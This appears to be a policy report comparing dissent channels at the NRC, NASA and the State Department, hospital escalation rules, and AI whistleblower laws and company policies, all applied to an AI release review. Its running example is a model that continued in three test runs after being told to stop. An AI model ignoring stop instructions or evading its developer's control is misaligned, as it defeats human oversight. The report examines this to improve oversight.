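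The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found that the process was valuable and generally worked as intended, but needed improvements. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gave a less favourable account after reviewing dissent channels at six federal agencies in 2020. Its *Stifling Dissent* reports that many federal employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. Some said they had suffered retaliation, while others had used a channel without trouble. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. Still, POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* says the group based many of its recommendations to other agencies on the NRC's practices.

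The NRC's main change in 2026 was to speed up its handling of objections. A non-concurrence had historically taken 59 business days, and the target for a DPO was 135, which the agency did not always meet. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives new targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a DPO. Staff first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, then rank its importance for safety. The people who handle the objection work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days.

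Faster answers should help objectors, because an answer that takes six months often comes after the decision has had its effect. But a presidential order to make licensing more efficient partly prompted the change, and two easy cases are little evidence of whether a panel can examine an earthquake fault in a month. The NRC's ranking of an objection also now determines how much attention it gets, so an objector who thinks hers is ranked too low first needs a way to challenge the ranking.

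### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a NASA engineer, Rodney Rocha, had much the same problem as the tester. Insulating foam had struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and he and his colleagues wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. The shuttle's managers decided not to request them. Rocha wrote an email that called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven people aboard died.

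The board recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their staff work alongside a project but don't report to its managers. When a decision leaves some risk to human life, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will take the risk must consent, and the project's management must formally accept it.

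NASA also has a *formal dissent* process for individuals. An employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or dissent. If she dissents, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. In an emergency, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. The manager who decides must record the decision, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Under the rules, dissents should be handled quickly, but there is no general deadline in days.

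The joint document is a good idea for release reviews because the launch manager and the tester would have to agree that three runs out of forty went wrong and that nobody had yet found out why. Anyone writing a summary would then find it harder to present the tester's doubt as a minor software fault.

The best-known use of the new arrangements came before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam might again come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overrode them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though one successful flight can't show that Griffin was right. He did know who disagreed and why when he made the decision, unlike the senior officials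 responsible for Challenger's launch in 1986.

Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA and had a duty to give an opinion, so their case is weak evidence about junior engineers. Consultants NASA hired after the accident reported in 2004 that employees still did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management, though that survey predates the current rules. NASA does not appear to publish yearly counts of formal dissents. Nick Schwellenbach, who investigated the six agencies for POGO, told Federal News Network that employees tended to use such channels rarely.

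### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats won a right to dissent after some of them signed a protest against the war in South-East Asia. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) recounts that a senior official received a call demanding that he fire the signers, and that he didn't. In February 1971 the State Department told officers that they could submit a dissenting statement if they could not agree with a report. The first procedures did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. The staff's Open Forum asked for an office that would have to act, and in April 1972 the department created the Dissent Channel, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

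A message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the Secretary of State. The office distributes it to senior officials and normally replies within 30 to 60 working days. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) limits the channel to disagreements about foreign policy, and complaints about broken laws or mismanagement go elsewhere. That makes it closer to what the tester needs than a channel for reporting broken rules, such as Anthropic's channel for noncompliance reports.

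According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), diplomats sent more than 250 messages through the State Department's Dissent Channel in its first three decades, or about eight a year, with a high of 30 in 1977 and a low of two in 2000. About 50 of the first 200 were on general topics such as housing allowances. Later use is difficult to track because the department treats the messages as sensitive and often classifies them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*.

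Secrecy also makes it hard to judge results. A 2023 article in The Foreign Service Journal reports that recent dissents have led to new policies, but one of its writers had overseen the channel and outsiders can't check the examples. One message that did become public shows that the normal timetable can be too slow for an urgent warning. On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, later told Congress that he had read their message and replied. Kabul fell on 15 August. A reply after 30 working days, the minimum of the department's normal range, would have come on 24 August.

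The rules forbid retaliation and protect the writers' identities within the department, but POGO's findings about fear came partly from State Department employees. After about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary suggested that they accept the policy or leave. A punished diplomat may also have less recourse than before. Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that the administration has limited an appeals board's power to challenge removals, asserting that the Secretary of State has the final say.

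| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC DPO | NASA formal dissent | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who considers it | Managers approving the document | Independent panel, then a senior manager | Next level of management | Policy Planning Staff and senior officials |
| Does the decision wait? | Usually | Usually not | Not automatically | No |
| Time for an answer | 11–15 business days (2026 target) | 11–21 business days (2026 target) | No general limit in days | Normally 30–60 working days |
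| Known use | About 10 a year or fewer, including DPOs | 2–3 a year from 2004 to 2014 | No published count found | About 8 a year in the first three decades |

In all of these systems, the employee has to start the process. The low numbers may mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, which the NRC encourages, or that people with serious concerns stay silent. The numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how often people with concerns speak up.

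### Fixed triggers in hospitals

Hospitals have better evidence on what happens when a rule requires staff to escalate a problem. Many have an emergency team that nurses can call when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. A nurse may hesitate because the call can look like criticism of the doctor in charge. Hospitals therefore set criteria, such as a very fast heart rate or low blood pressure, and nurses are supposed to call when a patient meets one, whatever anyone thinks of the doctor.

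DeVita and colleagues (2004) studied a Pittsburgh hospital before and after it introduced objective criteria for calling its medical emergency team. Calls rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, while cardiac arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed to the fall in arrests.

In a trial published in 2005, Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce an emergency team, with criteria for when to call it, or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new system made 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 with the system and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system still relied on staff to make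 the call, and they did so for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

Software can remove that step by sending alerts automatically, but somebody must still act on them. Bailey and colleagues (2013) sent such alerts to ward nurses and found no reduction in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent alerts directly to the emergency team in a randomised trial with 571 patients. Deaths and transfers again did not fall, though patients went home about a day earlier.

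Escobar and colleagues (2020) had more encouraging results from 19 hospitals in California. Specially trained nurses in a remote centre checked each alert, then contacted the hospital's emergency nurse, who followed a set procedure with the patient's doctor. Patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients before the system was introduced. The hospitals adopted the system one after another, but not in random order, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. Still, it is the only one of these three alert systems with a clear reduction in deaths, and it had the most elaborate arrangements for responding to alerts.

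These studies give good reason to expect that fixed triggers lead to more calls, but the evidence that they improve outcomes is mixed. For a release review, this suggests putting as much effort into the recipient's duties as into the trigger.

### What Martha's Rule adds

Martha Mills died in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13, after doctors failed to act on her family's warnings that she was getting worse. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can ask a different team for an urgent review if they think the patient's own team is not responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel.

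People made 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, and 5,660 of them (30%) concerned patients who were deteriorating. The calls led to 749 transfers to intensive or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), which cites NHS England. LBC's *Martha's Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports that July's total of 1,678 was the highest for any month.

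NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) divides the calls up to that March by who made them.

| Caller | Calls | Share concerning acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

The staff calls are the most relevant to the tester. Doctors and nurses already have ordinary ways to ask for help, and this route is for when they think the response has fallen short. They used it nearly 2,000 times to ask somebody outside the team to look at a patient, and in 60% of those cases the patient was deteriorating. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million people a month, so staff call very rarely, and nobody has counted how often they worried but did not call.

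The same data show why a fixed trigger can't replace judgement. Hospitals routinely combine measurements such as pulse and temperature into an early warning score. Among calls about deterioration for which staff had already recorded a score, 81% concerned patients whose score would not have triggered a review. Of those patients, 69% then received a transfer or another change in treatment. People use Martha's Rule when the usual system has not responded, so patients whom the score had already picked up are less likely to appear in the data. The 81% is therefore not the share of all deteriorating patients that the score misses.

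The counts also don't show that Martha's Rule saves lives. Some patients would have received the same treatment an hour later without a call, and the total rose partly because the number of participating hospital sites grew from 147 to 221. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare methods of escalation. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), an interim evaluation at three hospitals found that patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them more of a voice, but that hospitals needed to do better at telling callers what happened as a result. A fuller evaluation of outcomes is still to come.

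### Where paths break

An escalation path is of little use if it ends with the person whose decision the objector is challenging, as it can for a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who disagrees with the chair. Martha's Rule avoids this by sending a different team, and the DPO process does so by appointing a panel. NASA's technical authorities are the most independent of the three, because even their budgets do not depend on the project. At a smaller company, every senior person may have a stake in the launch, which is a reason to involve a board member or an outsider.

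The objection can also change on the way up, as the Bard reviewers' recommendation reportedly did. Attaching a form like the NRC's would preserve the reviewer's own words, provided nobody else could edit it.

A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. The NRC had a target for DPOs and did not always meet it, while the positions under challenge usually stayed in force. The launch manager has a reason to answer promptly if the launch slips by a day for each day an answer is late. Otherwise, he can wait until Thursday. Whether a late answer should automatically postpone a launch is a question about *holds*, which are temporary halts that last until a named person or body lifts them.

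Too many objections can also overwhelm the people who receive them. This has not obviously happened with Martha's Rule, since July's record total was about eight calls per hospital site. NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports that emergency departments in seven NHS trusts received only 69 calls during a pilot between September 2025 and March 2026. An AI company has no similar network of local teams to share the work. If a release produced 40 objections and each took a director half an hour, she would need 20 hours before Thursday and would probably read a summary instead.

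Sorting objections by importance and settling some early both help. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC develop "off-ramps" so that staff can resolve a DPO without escalating it. This is reasonable because many disagreements are misunderstandings. But a manager could also use a private conversation to talk someone out of a sound objection. Even when a reviewer withdraws an objection, the company should keep the original form and her reason for withdrawing it.

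### A path for a release decided in days

Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed borrowing these channels for AI. In a report on a scenario where the US government has taken over the development of highly capable AI, she recommends a dissent channel based mainly on the NRC's. She distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that have to resolve it, and prefers the second kind because the most important dissents would probably be about technical matters. She would also let a technical employee start an emergency pause in training. The employee might then have to justify the pause to internal compliance staff within an hour, and if the threat was credible, it would go to the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

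Nobody has tested this proposal, and a private company differs from a government project. The rising levels of approval would still suit a release review, because the longer the delay, the more senior the person who receives the objection. A representative who speaks for an anonymous objector would help less, because only one of the eight reviewers tested whether the model could break into computers, so everyone would know who had found the three runs.

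For the Thursday launch, a path built from these pieces might run as follows.

- By five o'clock on Monday, every form with an answer other than "approve" goes to the launch manager and to a duty reviewer who does not work on the launch.
- By noon on Tuesday, the launch manager answers in writing. He and the tester list the facts on which they agree.
- By five o'clock on Tuesday, the tester marks the answer as satisfactory or not. If she doesn't, or if no answer has come, the duty reviewer sends the unedited papers to a member of the board's safety committee. She does not have to ask.
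- By noon on Wednesday, the board member discusses the case with the chief executive. The company records the decision, the reasons and the name of whoever made it, and the tester receives a copy.

Some test results should start the same process without anyone filing a form. For example, the company could decide beforehand that any run in which a model continues after being told to stop goes to the duty reviewer. The tester then wouldn't have to decide whether three such runs out of forty were worth mentioning. The company would still need the form, because no list of triggers will include every problem, and somebody may notice something as vague as the sycophancy that OpenAI's testers sensed in 2025.

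A path like this would also give the launch manager an incentive to get the tester's answer changed, because "approve" would avoid a call to the board. The manager might ask her on Monday afternoon whether she really meant "not enough evidence". METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's follow-up to its 2026 survey. The duty reviewer should therefore receive the tester's form at the same time as the launch manager.

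Two days is enough time to decide who should take responsibility for an unexplained result, but not to explain it. The tester needs a week, and even the NRC's two quick trials took longer than that on average. A company that wants a technical answer, not just a more senior opinion, would have to hold its release checkpoint two or three weeks before launch, preferably before it announces the date.

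## Protection from retaliation and anonymous reporting

The tester's form has reached the duty reviewer and perhaps a board member, and the launch manager knows who wrote it. He may take it well, or he may leave her out of the next project, mark her down in her annual review or, in an extreme case, get her dismissed. Laws and company policies prohibit retaliation and sometimes let her report anonymously. Both protections lower c, the personal cost of objecting in the threshold formula, but only if they cover the kind of objection a reviewer makes.

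### Objecting to a lawful release

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and people who object to a release seldom allege any. For example, a tester may think a launch is unwise because nobody has explained three odd test runs, but in most places the company can legally launch anyway.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the gap remains in US federal law. It gives the hypothetical example of an employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law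 would have protected that employee, because federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply only to specific kinds of wrongdoing.

California's general whistleblower law covers every industry, but it too protects only reports of violations. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, goes further for AI developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who may report what.

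Any employee may report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may also report a specific and substantial danger, even if their company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

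The tester probably belongs to the protected group, since she assesses the risk of cyberattacks. A model that ignores an instruction to stop might be evading control, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough. She puts the probability of serious harm at 40% and doesn't know whether that harm would reach 50 casualties. LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from reporting. The law doesn't protect the two outside experts, because it leaves out contractors and evaluation companies.

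She has a better argument under SB 53 if the company has made specific promises. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose the company promised in its framework to explain, before releasing a model, every run in which the model ignored an instruction to stop. A Thursday launch would then violate the framework, and therefore the law, and any of the six employees could report it without estimating casualties. But this also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

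### An anonymous channel with monthly updates

Large developers must also give the protected group an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who makes a report receives a monthly update. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must notify staff of their rights in writing every year and ask them to acknowledge the notice. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue conditions for a large developer, though others probably do by now.

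Regular updates should reduce the sense of futility that keeps some people silent. They also make it harder for managers to keep the board from learning about a string of similar complaints. But a monthly update is far too slow for a launch three days away.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to establish. LawAI points out that she could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

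An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. The state can fine the company up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI thinks $10,000 will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit might deter such a company, but the employee has to bring it.

### New York, Europe and Congress

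New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53, so employees in New York rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to even one person can qualify.

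The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically violating them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A reviewer in Dublin could therefore argue that launching a model with an unexplained failure breaches that duty, though a reviewer in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive.

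The European rules protect many more people than California's do, including contractors, job applicants, board members and those who help someone report, but they offer less protection to a person who goes straight to a newspaper. The main exceptions, listed in the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, are when the authorities or the company failed to act in time, when the danger is imminent or obvious, or when a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

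The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closest to protecting the tester across the United States. It would cover reports of violations of federal law and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect contractors and former employees, and cover reports to a supervisor as well as to the government. A person who won her case would get her job back, with double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

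Whether a law protects internal reports matters a great deal for release reviews, because reviewers nearly always raise their objections within their own company. In 2018, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The employee in that case had told only his managers, so the section did not protect him.

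Even Grassley's wording may not clearly cover Monday's meeting. The bill covers a *failure to respond* to a danger, and when the tester first fills in her form, nobody has had a chance to respond yet. By answering "not enough evidence", she also doesn't claim to know that a specific danger exists. A court might read the bill broadly, but "not enough evidence" could have the weakest legal protection of any answer on the form, even when it is the most honest one.

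The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

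Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two authors is now reworking it to override only less strict state laws.

| Law | What a person may report | Contractors | Status |
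|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Violations of law | No | In force |
| SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53; for some staff, dangers from a catastrophic risk | No | In force |
| New York's general law | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Yes | In force |
| EU directive | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Yes | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
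| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal violations; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Yes | Pending in November 2026 |

### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages everyone still at the company from objecting.

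When an employee is dismissed soon after objecting to a release, it is hard to tell whether the dismissal was retaliation. Suppose 100 employees object in a year, and the company dismisses 6% of its staff annually for reasons unrelated to objections. That is about 1% every two months, so on average one of the 100 will, by coincidence, lose their job within two months of objecting, and colleagues will notice the timing. If the company also dismisses one objector as punishment, the two cases may look exactly alike.

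California therefore shifts the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Grassley's bill borrows a similar rule from a law that protects airline workers. These rules help with dismissals, demotions and other events that leave a record, but they help much less if colleagues stop inviting the tester to meetings, a consequence that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared.

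### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

A company policy can cover more than the law does. OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers, other people or society, such as one about gaps in testing or launch processes or about inadequate safeguards. The tester's concern about her three runs would clearly qualify, and she would not have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The policy also covers contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI, so it should protect outside experts too.

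OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This exception is reasonable, since raising a concern shouldn't make an employee immune from criticism, but it is also the obvious excuse for a manager who wants to punish an employee for speaking up.

OpenAI employees can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the team reply without learning who wrote them. The team discusses safety concerns with specialists and may pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team's main aim is to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

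This is useful if the tester's concern never reached the chief executive, but much less so if he has read about the three runs and wants to launch anyway, because the compliance team could then conclude that the right person had made an informed decision. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation.

The policy also treats safety concerns and misconduct differently. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some investigations, it may ask the employee 30 to 45 days later whether anyone has retaliated. For safety concerns, it promises to tell the employee when the review has finished, but the policy sets no deadline.

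### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, examined the first public version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In that version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. The officer also helps decide what the company releases, so an employee with doubts about a release might have had to report them to one of the people responsible for it.

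Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. Staff can now report by email or through an anonymous hotline, choose among several senior recipients, and make informal inquiries. An informal inquiry doesn't start an investigation unless the employee goes on to file a report. The board receives a report every quarter.

The informal route would let the tester ask whether launching with three unexplained runs breaks the policy. Asking is easy, so c is low, but p is also low if she stops there, because nobody has to investigate. If she learns that the launch complies with the policy, she has to go back to ordinary channels. AIWI noted that Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published.

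Anthropic also promised to monitor how well its system works, with internal and external reviews. AIWI called it the first frontier AI company to promise this publicly, and urged it to publish figures on reports, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report.

In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI had confirmed that it had a private policy, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. An outside expert can't read a private policy before agreeing to review a model, though the policy might be good.

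A good policy may also give employees few enforceable rights. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly grant those rights and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them.

### The exit agreements of 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. If he refused, he risked losing shares worth about $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. He refused, and his account led to press coverage. OpenAI then announced that it would not take back former employees' vested shares and would release them from these agreements unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only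 five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without saying so.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. Their letter, hosted by Law360, alleges that the agreements barred criticism, with no exception for reporting securities violations, and required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

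An exit agreement that penalizes speaking out can affect people who have no plans to leave. Managers have a reason to take a reviewer's objection seriously if she might resign and explain why when it fails, but they have less reason if doing so would cost her $2 million. The agreements also hide evidence, since former employees know best what happened at the checkpoints they attended.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October and revised it in January 2026. The policy now states that employees may go to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former tester could probably say publicly that she had opposed a launch, but describing the three runs might breach her confidentiality agreement.

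### Do protection and rewards lead to more reports?

Laboratory experiments offer some of the cleanest evidence on legal protection. In Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), participants played employers who could break the law, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. One form of protection required only that the employee believed the employer had broken the law, while a stricter form required supporting facts.

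Protection based on belief increased both true and false reports. An employee who expected to lose her job had a reason to invent a claim, because it would protect her from dismissal. False claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which made lawbreaking less risky for employers. The problem was smaller under the stricter rule. Similarly, p in the threshold formula falls when decision-makers hear many weak objections.

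SB 53, the EU directive and Grassley's bill all protect people who report what they reasonably believe. That standard is probably right for release reviews, because a rule that protected only proven claims would exclude a tester who needs another week to establish the facts. Most false alarms at a checkpoint should also be honest mistakes, unlike the invented claims in the experiment. OpenAI's policy protects honest mistakes but not claims that the employee knows to be false.

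Financial rewards can also increase reporting. In an experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), participants could report lawbreaking that benefited their firm and harmed the public. Money made them significantly more likely to report, without substantially weakening their other motives. In some versions, members of the public could also judge the person who reported, which encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public understood it less well.

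That finding is a concern for AI reviewers. A reviewer who delays a popular product over three odd runs out of forty may expect more blame than praise, because most people can see why fraud is wrong but would see the odd runs as a technicality. Grassley's bill offers no reward, and paying reviewers for each objection would invite false alarms.

### Hotlines, lawsuits and hospital guardians

Stubben and Welch (2020) examined more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand listed US companies. Companies whose staff used the internal reporting system one standard deviation more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over three years. Well-managed companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the study can't show that internal reporting prevents lawsuits. It does suggest that a board shouldn't take a large number of reports as bad news.

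National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England have Freedom to Speak Up guardians, staff members whom colleagues can approach with a concern. The number of cases the guardians handled rose 58%, from 20,362 in 2021–22 to 32,167 in 2023–24. Yet in both the 2021 and 2023 NHS staff surveys, about 62% of employees felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them. Only about half were confident that their organisation would address a concern.

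An increase in cases does not necessarily mean that staff feel safer, because the number of guardians also grew, more people learned about them, and the NHS may have had more problems to report. About a fifth of the cases in 2023–24 involved patient safety, and roughly twice as many involved bad behaviour by colleagues. An AI company that counted every hotline report as a safety concern could easily misjudge how well its hotline worked.

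Evidence on retaliation is harder to interpret. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, and people who reported internally first made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the 75% applied to everyone who reports, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of others: (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

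But the 75% covers only successful cases. A company also can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so people who went only to the SEC were safer partly because they were harder to identify. A reviewer at a release checkpoint can't keep an objection from the company, because the checkpoint exists to inform the company.

### What AI employees have done

AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies. It gives no figures with the claim to show how common the problem is.

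AIWI has also published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, chosen from more than 70. In all six cases with a named whistleblower, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. One of the six still works for the company where they raised concerns.

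These cases show that reporting can have an effect, and that it can harm the person who reports even if they win in court. Like the five releases described earlier, they can't show how often either happens.

In the other 16 cases, insiders spoke to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. In the one case directly about releases, insiders alleged in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. As with the GPT-4o complaints in 2024, it is unclear whether anyone objected at the time.

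### When only eight people saw the evidence

Anonymity protects a reporter less when fewer people could have written the report. In a company of 4,096 employees, it would take 12 clues to identify the author if each clue ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Among eight reviewers, it would take only three, such as who attended the meeting, who opened a certain file and who had asked for more time.

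OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that could identify people who use the Integrity Line. That protects the tester from a technical trace, but any report that mentions the three runs still points to her, because only she knew about them.

A determined company can also look for clues to who made an anonymous report. In one of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a custom version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. The team gave it access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news articles with these records and find out which employees had seen the leaked information. The case concerns press leaks, not reports to the Integrity Line, but employees who hear about it may trust any anonymous channel less.

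The threshold formula shows how poor anonymity can be worse than none. Suppose an anonymous report costs the tester 1 in time and worry, and identification would cost her another 5. If r is the chance that someone identifies her, then

c = 1 + 5r.

Suppose p = 0.2, B = 50 and s = 0. If r is 0.1, c is 1.5 and the threshold is 15%, and three of the eight reviewers would report. If r is 0.9, c rises to 5.5 and the threshold to 55%, which is higher than the 50% for objecting openly, and nobody would report. An anonymous report may also have a smaller effect, because its readers can't easily question the author or judge her expertise. A reporting line that allows replies, like OpenAI's, reduces that problem, though each answer she gives may help identify her.

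Adding random errors to answers can give people who report a problem some deniability. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this in a telephone survey about harassment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the survey software changed a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so nobody could be sure that a recorded "yes" was genuine. After correcting for these changes, reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%, from starting rates of under 2%.

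The method needs a large group. Suppose a company with eight reviewers changed 20% of their "no concern" answers to "concern". If only the tester had a real concern, the chair would see an average of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 concerns. If nobody had one, the average would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The chair could hardly tell the two cases apart after a single meeting. The method also hides what each concern is about, so the launch team can't investigate it.

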